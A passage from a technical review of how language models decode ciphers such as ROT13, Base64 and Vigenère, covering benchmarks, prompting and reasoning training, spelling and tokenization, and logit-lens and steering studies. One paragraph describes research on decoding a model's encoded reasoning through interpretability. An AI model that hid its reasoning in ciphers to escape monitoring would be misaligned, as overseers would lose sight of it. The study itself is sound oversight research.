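| Rail Fence | 2.3× | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Playfair | 2.3× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vigenère | 2.4× | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AES | 4.8× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
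| RSA | 13.7× | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Token inflation doesn't predict success by itself. Rail Fence, Playfair and Vigenère add slightly fewer tokens than the Caesar cipher does, yet the models failed on all three. Morse code makes the text almost seven times as long in tokens, and the models decoded it well. According to the benchmark, inflation hurts performance unless the model saw plenty of the code in pre-training, as it did with Morse.

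The comparison between Morse and Bacon supports that explanation, but the two codes differ in another way. Bacon's cipher encodes each letter as five As and Bs, and the ciphertext in the benchmark's sample is one unbroken string. The tokenizer can split that string anywhere, so a model has to count off groups of five to know where each letter begins. Morse code normally has a gap after every letter. The benchmark also limited replies to 1,536 tokens, and the average Bacon ciphertext takes 760, so a model that copied out the message would have used about half the limit. Repeating the test with a space after every fifth character would show how much of the failure comes from losing count.

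The zeros in the table mean different things. For AES, the standard cipher of modern computing, the benchmark used a random 128-bit key, one of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. No person or computer could decode these messages, so the result has no bearing on what pre-training teaches. RSA, as people use it in practice, is also unbreakable by ordinary means, but the benchmark's version is easy to break because it relies on nobody factoring 3,233 into 53 × 61. It also seems to encrypt one character at a time, so a given character always becomes the same number. Rail Fence, which writes a message in a zigzag over three rows and then reads off the rows, is easy to decode with pencil and paper. Failure there is more informative, although it may come from the same trouble with single characters seen with SwapPairs.

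The benchmark's data do not fully support its conclusion that models decode only the methods found in their pre-training text and cannot generalise to arbitrary substitutions. Its only shift cipher is rot-3, which is both common and easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark's strongest model, also decoded most of the ParityShift texts in CipherBank.

### Substitution with an unknown key

Codebreaking gets much harder when the key is a random rearrangement of the alphabet and the solver doesn't know the language. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) encrypted well-known languages this way to study how models learn a language they have never seen from a prompt. To check that the encryption hid the original languages, they asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and translate it into English. They used 150 passages in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu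 and Polish.

GPT-5.1 failed at every stage. Its deciphered text scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match the correct text. That score is close to random. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently identified it as English. Its translations were somewhat better when the prompt included the meanings of individual words, but it produced them by piecing those meanings together.

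Bafna and colleagues point out that breaking such a cipher takes expertise and a lot of ciphertext, and that a model with training or better prompts might succeed. On that view, the result is weak evidence about pre-training. The word meanings were still valuable clues. In their encrypted Spanish, for example, "golñífó" appears with the meaning "brother". A solver who suspected Spanish would try "hermano", which has the right length, and learn seven letters at once. In most cases GPT-5.1 did not identify the language, so the test measures its skill at codebreaking and gives almost no evidence about whether it could decode with a known key.

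ChatGPT with GPT-5 has also failed on English puzzles of this kind. *ALICE* (2025), which presents a network built for substitution ciphers, describes one attempt in which the model dropped a letter from a word to make a wrong solution fit, and a longer one in which it gave no answer. The paper suggests that the model may guess from letter and word frequencies and fill the gaps with plausible words. Two examples are too few to establish a failure rate or an explanation.

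### Meaning without a rule

Language models can recover a surprising amount of a text by filling gaps with plausible words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English texts with invented words and asked models to translate the result. The replacements were random strings, so no procedure could turn them back into the originals. The texts kept their word order, small words such as "the" and "if", endings such as "-ing", and any numbers. Repeated words had the same replacement each time.

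One text was an ESPN sports item, which the researchers tested on the day it was published to be sure that no model had trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro decoded "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which is almost exactly right. It also recovered the one-year deal for $12 million. However, it named the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins, and it described an underpaid player as having been put on waivers.

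o3 reconstructed a Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw as a question about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a nearly faithful account of someone worrying about Dutch smoked beef. In the most extreme case, they replaced every content word in a passage about American law with the word BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro still worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law and restored "Massachusetts", but it wrote about cigarette packages instead of hearing aids. That passage came from a published paper, so it may have been in the model's training data.

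Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose these examples as illustrations, and their full results are still to come. But if a model can recover this much with no information from the letters, a fluent answer with the right general meaning is poor evidence that it decoded anything. In the cryptanalysis benchmark, weaker models that rarely decoded a text exactly still scored 0.80 to 0.83 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and has a maximum of 1.

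The errors are just as useful, because they fall on the teams, the bacon and the hearing aids, which can't be inferred from context. Exact matches on names are therefore much harder to explain as guesses. CipherBank's texts are full of personal and company details, and its scoring counts the whole answer as wrong if one name is wrong.

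## The effect of written-out steps and reasoning training

Nearly all the models in these tests had gone through both pre-training and post-training, and many wrote out some steps before they answered. Their scores therefore reflect both what they learned from web text and what developers added later. The effect of how a model works through the message is easy to isolate, because any gain must come from this if the model stays the same and only the prompt changes.

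### One cipher, four prompts

Prabhakar and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-4 in 2024. They ranked seven-letter strings by how probable GPT-2 finds them after the words "The word is", and sorted them into five groups. The likeliest group contains words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely contains strings such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". GPT-4 had to decode 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, or 12,500 messages for a full run. The researchers used four prompts:

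| Prompt | What it shows the model | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The rule and one solved example | Zero at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | The rule and an example that works through each letter | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic | A number for each letter, and the subtraction for each one | Better than letter by letter, and best at ROT13 |
| Numbers only | The same subtraction on a list of numbers, with no letters | Nearly perfect |

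In the last prompt, "fgnl" becomes "5,6,13,11", and the correct answer is "18,19,0,24". GPT-4 solved these problems almost every time, and most of its few errors came from replies that hit the 200-token limit. It could subtract the key and wrap around at any shift, so weak arithmetic can't explain why it averaged only 32 percent on letters.

The gap between letters and numbers has several possible sources. To decode letters, the model must identify each one's place in the alphabet, extract single letters from longer tokens, and join the results into a word. GPT-4 did better with the arithmetic prompt, which supplies the letters' places and the formula, but its accuracy still depended on the key and peaked at ROT13. Mistakes about the letters' places therefore explain only some of the errors. The others must come from reading the ciphertext or writing the answer.

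GPT-4's near-perfect score on numbers shows that it could reliably do arithmetic on small numbers, though it failed to use this ability when it had to answer immediately. The score is not evidence that GPT-4 learned a decoding rule in pre-training, because the prompt contained the formula.

### Distance, frequency and likelihood

Prabhakar and colleagues used a logistic regression to find out what GPT-4's accuracy on letters depended on. This method estimates how much each of several quantities raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer while the others stay constant. Their model was:

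```
correct ~ input log-probability + output log-probability
          + shift frequency + shift level
          + min(shift level, 26 − shift level)
```

The two log-probabilities are those GPT-2 assigns to the ciphertext and the plaintext. Shift frequency is the number of web pages McCoy and colleagues counted for each key. Shift level is the number of places a model moves each letter if it always counts backwards, and the last term is the number of places if it moves in whichever direction is shorter.

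Every term except the input log-probability was statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With so many answers, even a small effect would be significant, so the p-values are a poor measure of how much each factor matters. Accuracy is a better one. On ROT13, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of the most likely words and 26 percent of the least likely strings.

Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, as the mixed account predicts for a model that can shift letters in either direction. The steps GPT-4 wrote out support this. In rot-22, "stay" becomes "opwu", and a solver can recover it by moving each letter back 22 places or forward four. Confusing the two and moving back four gives "klsq". In GPT-4's steps for rot-20 to rot-23, Prabhakar and colleagues found that the most common shifts were the correct one and the one that results from this confusion. Some of the model's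 errors therefore come from running a correct method in the wrong direction rather than from random slips.

ROT13 breaks the pattern with a peak in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. The regression alone is weak support for that explanation, because the evidence for an effect of frequency comes mostly from this one key. The peak could also arise because shifting 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter, so confusing the two directions does no harm. But if that were the whole explanation, GPT-4's written steps should have been unusually accurate at ROT13, and they weren't.

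### Wrong steps, right answers

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it gave as its answer. Each row of the table shows how many of 100 words had each outcome. The steps count as right only if all seven letters are right.

| Words and key | Steps and answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps and answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
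| Likely, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely, ROT13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely, ROT13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words, GPT-4 got all the steps right 26 times in rot-4 and 16 times in ROT13, which would fit with longer shifts causing more errors. But its final answers were right 53 times in rot-4 and 70 times in ROT13. So ROT13's advantage arises when the model turns the steps into an answer.

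Some of these repairs need no knowledge of the cipher. GPT-4 wrote 16 perfect sets of steps in 100, so if each letter is right independently, it got about 77 percent of letters right, or between five and six of the seven. Someone who sees "marimer" can guess "mariner". Such guesses probably account for many of the 34 repairs in rot-4 and a good share of the 55 in ROT13.

Guessing from the other letters can't explain the repairs to unlikely strings, because nobody can guess "xcbrouw" from six of its letters. GPT-4 repaired one set of wrong steps out of 79 in rot-4 and 19 out of 84 in ROT13. The information for those 19 must have come from the ciphertext itself, by a route that was available in ROT13 and almost absent in rot-4. These cases are the paper's best evidence, better than the peak in accuracy, for the second, memorised path that the mixed account allows for in ROT13.

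The likelihood of the string also affected GPT-4's final answers. Even after writing every letter of an unlikely string correctly in its steps, GPT-4 gave the wrong final answer in 14 of 21 cases in rot-4 and 9 of 16 in ROT13. For likely words, its final answer was wrong after correct steps in 8 of 42 cases across the two keys. The paper reports that final answers were generally less accurate than the letters from the steps would have been if joined together, but at these two keys that is true only of unlikely strings in rot-4.

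### Hiding the steps

Written steps could help because the model uses the decoded letters when it writes the answer, or because the extra length gives the network more computation before it answers. To tell these apart, Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 go through the same numbered list but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. A second version of the prompt explained the substitution and told the model to keep thinking of the right letter without writing it down.

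Accuracy fell back to about the level of direct decoding in both versions. The model had as many steps as before and lacked only the letters, so the gain came from the letters. Many of the answers were words about computing and secrecy, such as "encryption", "code cracker" and "Javascript", which are likely to follow a prompt about ciphers. In 2023, GPT-4 had made similar mistakes on whole sentences encoded with rare keys.

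The worked example in the prompt mattered much less. In one version, the researchers replaced its decoded letters with random ones, so that f became w and g became a. In another, the text described ROT13 while the example used a shift of 14. In both cases, GPT-4 did about as well as with a correct example. The example therefore taught GPT-4 to write one letter per line, and the model must have learned the shift in training or worked it out from the one-sentence description. So the 32 percent figure does not measure how well GPT-4 learns a cipher from a demonstration.

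The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. On ROT13 with written steps, GPT-4 scored 30 percent at 0 and 0.33 percent at 1. It often ranked the right letter first, but only by a small margin. If it had been applying an exact rule, it would have put almost all the probability on the right letter, and temperature would hardly have mattered. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar overall trends.

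### Models that OpenAI and others trained to reason

GPT-4 needed a prompt to write out its steps, but models with reasoning training do so by default. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* tested it on the shift ciphers from the 2023 study.

In ROT13, o1 correctly decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and 47 percent of the least likely, so its accuracy fell as messages became less likely, as it did for earlier models. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it takes, and o1 used more of them on unlikely messages but still got more of those messages wrong.

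The effect of the key was smaller. On likely sentences, o1 did about equally well in ROT13 and rot-12, whereas all the older models had shown a clear gap. Equal scores near the top of the scale can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers repeated the comparison with less likely plaintexts. On both the medium and the unlikely messages, o1 was more accurate in ROT13. It also used far more tokens on rot-12, even where accuracy was the same. A person who knew the ROT13 table by heart but had to count letters for every other key would show much the same pattern.

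The researchers suggest two ways likelihood could still affect a model like this. The model may drift towards likely text whenever it writes, as GPT-4 did when it joined its letters into a word. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and prefer one that ends in a plausible sentence, which would be a bias that the reasoning itself introduces or strengthens.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, can still get the final step wrong. Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". Its intermediate steps were correct, but all five answers were wrong. Four swapped two neighbouring letters, as in "copthz" and "udnelr", and the fifth had one wrong letter. R1 did decode the string in the other direction, after a long chain of reasoning that repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it wasn't English. Five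 attempts at one string can't establish a failure rate, but the errors are the same kind as GPT-4's and occur where the model has to write an improbable string.

By 2026, models could write out their steps without a special prompt. The DeepSeek reasoning that Sweigart printed in April begins by copying the ciphertext with a space between all the letters. This undoes the tokenizer's grouping, so later steps can refer to one letter at a time. The model got all 51 letters of the message right. At the 77 percent accuracy per letter implied by GPT-4's written steps, a perfect result would occur about once in 600,000 attempts. The comparison favors the newer model because its message was an ordinary English sentence, and it could use each word it had recovered to check the letters. The result also comes from only one message, in the most familiar key.

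### What post-training may have added

GPT-4's peak at ROT13 most likely came from pre-training, since an artificial practice set need not share the web's preference for ROT13. The Caesar cipher task that Stojanovski and colleagues offer for reinforcement learning allows any key from 1 to 25, and if it draws them evenly, ROT13 comes up 4 percent of the time. Its harder setting uses only keys from 15 to 25, which excludes all three common keys. It is less certain that DeepSeek's tidy procedure came from post-training.

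A model whose accuracy doesn't spike on common keys is harder to interpret, because practice on generated ciphers and a general rule learned in pre-training would produce the same scores. Developers of recent commercial models have not disclosed their post-training data, so high scores on rare keys are good evidence that these models can decode ciphers but show little about what pre-training does on its own.

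Telling a model to answer directly doesn't undo its reasoning training. GPT-5 can decode Base64 with almost no reasoning, for example, but its weights have still been through that training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a Stanford-led team used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model, with 3 billion weights, on 40 separate tasks, including the Caesar cipher. They then cut the model's written reasoning short at each token and made it answer, to see how much the answer depended on the remaining reasoning.

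In 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and unclear, copies of the model trained to answer without reasoning did as well as the copies that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned scored an average of 18 percentage points higher. Post-training can therefore improve direct answers as well as written-out ones, at least on some tasks. If a model's training history is unknown, a good score on direct answers may come from pre-training, post-training or both.

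A model told to answer directly may still write out steps. Prabhakar and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on examples of written reasoning, did so when given the direct prompt. Its score on that prompt therefore measures written-out decoding, and the letter-by-letter prompt raised the score further.

In Musawi and Lu's test, GPT-4o wrote out the letters when decoding but gave only the answer when encoding. At shift 6 it decoded most of the English phrases but encoded none. Musawi and Lu infer that OpenAI trained the model mainly on decoding tasks. That is possible, but people may also ask chatbots to decode far more often than to encode, in which case ordinary instruction data would contain more worked examples of decoding. Web tutorials could have the same bias. The results establish only that GPT-4o learned to treat the two directions differently, and that its decoding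 scores benefit from written-out steps it doesn't use when encoding.

Practice on different tasks may also help. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles and found that its score on algebra, which it hadn't practised, rose from 24 to 53 percent. Their example configuration for this kind of training contains ten tasks, including base conversion, string manipulation and the Caesar cipher. If skills transfer this readily, a developer could improve a model's decoding without giving it a cipher, and even a complete list of the training tasks wouldn't show where the skill came from.

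### Before and after

The cleanest evidence would come from testing one model before and after post-training. Musawi and Lu's results allow a rough version of this, because they include two Qwen models of the same size, Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Both were free to write out their steps:

| Task | Shift | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding English phrases | 3 | 0% | 20% |
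| Encoding English phrases | 6 | 0% | 8% |
| Encoding English phrases | 9 | 0% | 8% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 3 | 8% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense words | 3 | 0% | 4% |

QwQ-32B encoded nine of the 75 English phrases and Qwen2.5-32B encoded none, a difference too large to be due to chance. On nonsense words, neither model got more than two of the 25 right at any shift. QwQ-32B scored zero on decoding partly because of its token limit, so the table understates the benefit of reasoning training. Qwen2.5-32B had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not start from a model with only pre-training. Its combined scores imply that it decoded 28 percent of the English phrases at shift 3 and 20 percent at shift 6, so it could do some written-out decoding before any reasoning training.

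A base model, which has had only pre-training, would be a better starting point. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 35 kinds of logic puzzle, including ciphers, and used it to train Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning, with no instruction tuning first. A program checked each answer, and the model earned a reward only if the answer was right and in the required format. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the puzzles rose from 1.6 percent to 52.9 percent. The instruction-tuned model of the same size, without this training, scored 12 percent.

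The rise from 1.6 percent may overstate how much of the ability came from post-training. A base model has learned to continue documents but not to treat a prompt as a request, so it may ramble or stop without a clear answer on a puzzle it could solve. The instruction-tuned model's 12 percent suggests that some of the ability was already there and the model only had to learn to respond to prompts. The scores don't show how much of the rise took place on ciphers, because they are averages over all the puzzles, and the validation set has only ten problems of each kind.

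Of the models in the experiments described so far, only the four in Fang and colleagues' study of swapped tokens were tested on a cipher without instruction tuning, and they never had to write out the plaintext. Nobody appears to have published decoding scores for a base model whose training text is public, such as OLMo or Pythia. With such a model, researchers could count the ciphers in the actual training data, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to use a web collection as a stand-in. They could also be sure that no one had added a Caesar cipher task after pre-training.

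## What happens inside the model

A stored letter table, a shift procedure and a learned translation can all produce the same plaintext, so accuracy scores alone don't reveal which one a model uses. When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can examine the numbers the network computes between the ciphertext and the answer, but few have done this for ciphers. More work has studied whether models can identify the letters inside a token, a basic requirement for decoding. GPT-4 could subtract a key from a list of numbers almost perfectly but still failed on most letters, so access to the letters is probably a large part of the problem.

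### Spelling a word and using the spelling

A network represents each incoming token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and a similar model, RoBERTa, held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies, though neither model had seen its tokens paired with their letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, spelled more than 99 percent of English test words correctly after seeing 20 examples, while much smaller models did badly.

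To decode a cipher, a model has to manipulate letters as well as know how words are spelled. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested both abilities in 13 models with 7 to 132 billion weights. Most could write "there" as "t h e r e" and reverse this. They did much worse when asked whether "there" contains a "c", or to replace every "e" in it with "a". The same models could usually answer the equivalent questions about words in a sentence, so they understood the instructions. The largest gap was in insertion, where Command-R+ was 72.8 percentage points less accurate with letters than with words.

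Replacing every "e" with "a" is a single letter substitution, while a shift cipher makes up to 26 at once. The test was also easy because it used only the 1,000 most frequent words.

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, built a much larger test from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They asked seven models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, about the number and position of letters:

| Question about a string | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
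|---|---|---|
| How often does a given letter occur? | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a given letter first occur? | 44% | 65% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32% | 63% |

These models therefore find it harder to tell where a letter is than whether it is present, which makes ciphers harder to decode. Rail Fence moves letters to new positions, and Base64 encodes a letter differently depending on where it falls in a group of three. Even a shift cipher requires the letters in the right order.

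GPT-4o made more errors about a letter's position when the letter was inside a longer token. The correlation was only about −0.25, but no other property of the word or its tokens predicted the errors better, and the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered. Letters may therefore be easier to read in ciphertext than in ordinary English, because tokenizers break ciphertext into shorter pieces, with rot-3 text taking about 2.5 times as many tokens as its plaintext. If so, a model would have most of its trouble with letters when it writes the English word in decoding, or reads it in encoding. In one example that fits this pattern, GPT-4o listed all the letters correctly but then wrote "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

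Newer models still sometimes have this problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 fail on variations of the question about the number of Rs in "strawberry". The screenshots were selected, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

### How web text teaches spelling

People seldom write out the letters of a word, so it is not obvious how a model learns them by predicting the next token. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small GPT-style model on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter. Guessing would be right half the time, while the classifier was right 61.4 percent of the time at the first saved checkpoint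 and 66.7 percent at the last. With embeddings from GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, it reached 84 percent.

Some of this knowledge comes from the rules of English spelling. Sato and Sasano cut every word into pieces of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". For pieces that continue a word, the classifier was right 80.3 percent of the time, because the previous piece limits which letters can follow. For pieces that begin a word, it did no better than chance. Meaning helps too, since words that end in "-ed" or "-ly" tend to behave alike. When the researchers swapped each token for a fixed random string, which kept the grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 53.8 percent.

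In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) found that the ability to use letters emerges much more abruptly. They trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks, such as deleting a letter or reversing a word. On the letter tasks, the models' accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger. With 8,192 multi-letter tokens, a model with 10 million weights had still not improved after 750,000 training steps. A model with 150 million weights improved after 81,000 steps, or after 110,000 when the vocabulary was twice as large.

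The two results are compatible. A classifier can detect partial knowledge of letters early on, but a model can't reverse a word until it knows every letter and its place. Cosma and colleagues trained their models directly on the tasks, which differs from pre-training on web text. Even so, their result agrees with *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, which followed real pre-training and found that models had difficulty with reversal tasks. If direct decoding depends on model size in the same way, that would help explain why models with 8 billion weights do so badly on Base64.

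Even in models that spell well, a token's embedding doesn't hold its complete spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama 3 8B spelled 94 percent of its longer lower-case tokens without a mistake. But a classifier given only the embeddings could reliably recover only the first letter, and it did worse with each later one. When they applied the classifier to the network's internal layers, its accuracy jumped slightly before the middle layer. So the model works out most of a token's spelling in its layers, and to decode a cipher that depends on the letters, it must do this first or find a way around it.

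### Ten ciphers and fifteen words

*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gross, Kaya and colleagues, is the most direct study of what models do with ciphers internally. The researchers chose ten ciphers and 15 common English words, such as "water", "machine" and "sister". In one task, the model had to translate a word into the cipher. In the other, it read a short definition and gave the matching word in the cipher. Every prompt named the cipher and included two or three solved examples, and the models were told not to reason first. Each model answered 30 prompts per cipher, and only exact matches counted as correct.

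| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Caesar (shift 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Rail Fence (two rows) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |

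Both tasks require ciphertext as output, so these scores measure encoding. Some of the zeros also reflect near misses, because Llama and Gemma were often wrong by only one or two characters.

GPT-5's result on the Vigenère cipher is the hardest to explain as memorization. The keyword was "key", which shifts successive letters by 10, 4 and 24 places and turns "water" into "gerov". Few web pages can contain that pair. The prompt template has no place for the keyword, so GPT-5 must have worked it out from the examples or guessed it, and "key" is an easy guess. In CipherBank, o1 decoded only 7 percent of Vigenère texts, but the texts averaged 134 characters and the prompt didn't name the cipher.

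Gemma's scores look more like the result of recalling known strings than of applying a rule. It wrote 16 of 30 words correctly in Base64 but none in ROT13 or rot-3, which have simpler rules. A common word on its own has a single Base64 spelling ("water" is always "d2F0ZXI="). Barton-Cooper found that small models could encode common words and little else. The 30 words are the same 15 words used in two tasks, so Gemma may have known as few as eight of these strings.

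### Reading the layers with the logit lens

A transformer processes text in layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers for every token position. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this final step after an intermediate layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. The method can miss information that earlier layers store in a different format from the last one.

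Gross and colleagues applied it to prompts that the three small models had answered correctly. When the models turned a cipher into English, the whole English word appeared as a single token, with no letter-by-letter stage.

The choice of words made this result almost inevitable, whether or not the models used translation or recall. The researchers picked words that are single tokens, so the model has to produce the answer in one go. Even a network that had shifted every letter by rule in its earlier layers would end by outputting "water", and the lens can only display tokens from the vocabulary. The result shows that the models did not build up the plaintext one letter at a time in their provisional outputs, but it doesn't show how they got from the ciphertext to the word.

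*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given unencrypted text split into single characters reconstruct representations of the whole words in their hidden states and use them to understand the text. A model decoding a cipher could do the same once it had converted the letters.

Encoding reveals more than decoding because a ciphertext takes several tokens to write. When asked for "water" in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits, Llama 3.1 8B should answer "w4t3r". The English word appeared in layers 22 to 24 of 32. Around layer 28 it split into smaller pieces, first "wat", then "wa", then "w", and the conversion to Leetspeak came only in the last two layers. For the next token, the model went from "ate" to "4". Qwen followed the same order, with the word at layer 32, the split at layers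 34 and 35, and the cipher characters in the last two of its 36 layers.

If Llama had stored "w4t3r" as the partner of "water", it would not have had to split the word. The split therefore suggests that Llama converts the word in small pieces. It doesn't show whether the conversion uses a table or a calculation, but two layers are probably too few for a model to count 13 places along the alphabet one step at a time. Any shift there would then have to be a lookup or a single operation.

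Gemma behaved differently on Base64. Neither the English word nor any piece of it appeared, and the first two Base64 characters came up directly. This is what one would expect if Gemma had memorized the string, and it fits Gemma's uneven scores, although the lens could have missed an intermediate step.

The evidence is thinner than the paper's summary of common patterns suggests. The researchers examined only correct answers, and Llama's correct answers were all in Leetspeak, Pig Latin and Rail Fence. Leetspeak leaves three of the five letters of "water" unchanged. Of the three models, only Qwen wrote a shift cipher correctly, in 17 of 60 attempts. The traces therefore provide very little evidence about how a model shifts letters, and none about GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has not published.

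A larger model shows the same pattern after training on ROT13. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on about 85,500 examples of ROT13 text, because none of the open models they tried could write legible ROT13 on request. As the fine-tuned model wrote each encoded word, the logit lens revealed the English word in the later middle layers, most clearly around layer 58. Since Fang and Marks taught the model the cipher directly, this doesn't show what pre-training contributes. They also note that their light form of fine-tuning may have left the model's English-based middle layers largely unchanged.

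Gross and colleagues compare the pattern to translation. Earlier studies found that multilingual models often pass through something close to English in the middle layers and switch to the target language near the end. The comparison works well for writing ciphertext. But a translator has to store a separate translation for each word, since the French "eau" can't be predicted from "water". A cipher has a rule for every letter, so a late conversion is equally consistent with applying that rule and with looking up words in a stored vocabulary.

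### Steering towards a cipher

Steering alters a network's internal state to see how the output changes, whereas the logit lens only observes the network. Researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a reply in ROT13 and the same reply in English, and record the network's activity on each. The average difference in activity is the steering vector. Adding it to the network's activity on a new prompt should push the answer towards ROT13, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

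Gross and colleagues added such vectors at layers 7 to 14. The vectors produced useful responses only in Llama models. In Gemma and Qwen, they had no effect at ordinary strengths and produced mostly random text at very high ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ROT13 vector made the model answer some ordinary questions in Swahili, Welsh, Somali or Greek, none of which it officially supports.

The researchers also compared Llama's average representations of 16 languages and ten ciphers. The ciphers formed a cluster, and some less common languages, such as Inupiaq and Amharic, were close to it. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama represents ciphers somewhat like languages it has rarely seen.

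One less interesting explanation is that the vector is the difference between ROT13 and English, so adding it pushes the model away from English as well as towards ROT13, which could move it towards Welsh. Another is that ciphertext and rare languages are superficially similar, since tokenizers break both into many short pieces.

The vectors for other shifts test the rule account more directly. Gross and colleagues repeated the procedure with examples in rot-7 and rot-21. If a model had a general shift with an adjustable key, a vector made from rot-7 text might set the key to 7. Llama 3.2 3B instead answered mostly in ROT13, with some English, when the prompt was a definition or a request for a cipher. On ordinary questions, it also produced text in rot-3. The larger Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent and answered in ROT13, Pig Latin, Atbash or reversed text. Gross and colleagues conclude that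 the models default to the shifts they have learned best.

This counts against an adjustable shift in these two models and fits the frequency account well, but it isn't a strong test. A vector averaged over many texts may capture little more than "this is encoded", in which case the model would fall back on the encoding it has seen most. GPT-4o also assigned the labels, and it may be too ready to recognise ROT13 because it knows that cipher far better than rot-7. The result is also not very surprising for Llama 3.1 8B, which had failed to write a single word correctly in ROT13 or rot-3 even when given solved examples.

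The transformer design doesn't prevent a network from holding an arbitrary key. The network in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained only on ciphers, matched or slightly beat a codebreaking method based on letter frequencies. The small Llama models' shortcomings are more likely due to their size and training text.

### A general way of adding

Decoding a shift cipher is arithmetic on a cycle, and pre-trained models can do arithmetic on other cycles, such as the months of the year. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of questions about months, 92 percent about weekdays and 97 percent about hours.

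To find the month six months after August, the network adds ordinary numbers rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. August is the eighth month, 6 + 8 is 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. To check this, the researchers took the part of the network's activity that carries the result in the August question and copied it into a plain addition prompt. In over 60 percent of these transplants, the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, so that 14 came out as 114. It never answered with a month. The reverse transplant, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February. Unlike the logit lens, these experiments show that the network uses the number, because changing it changes the answer.

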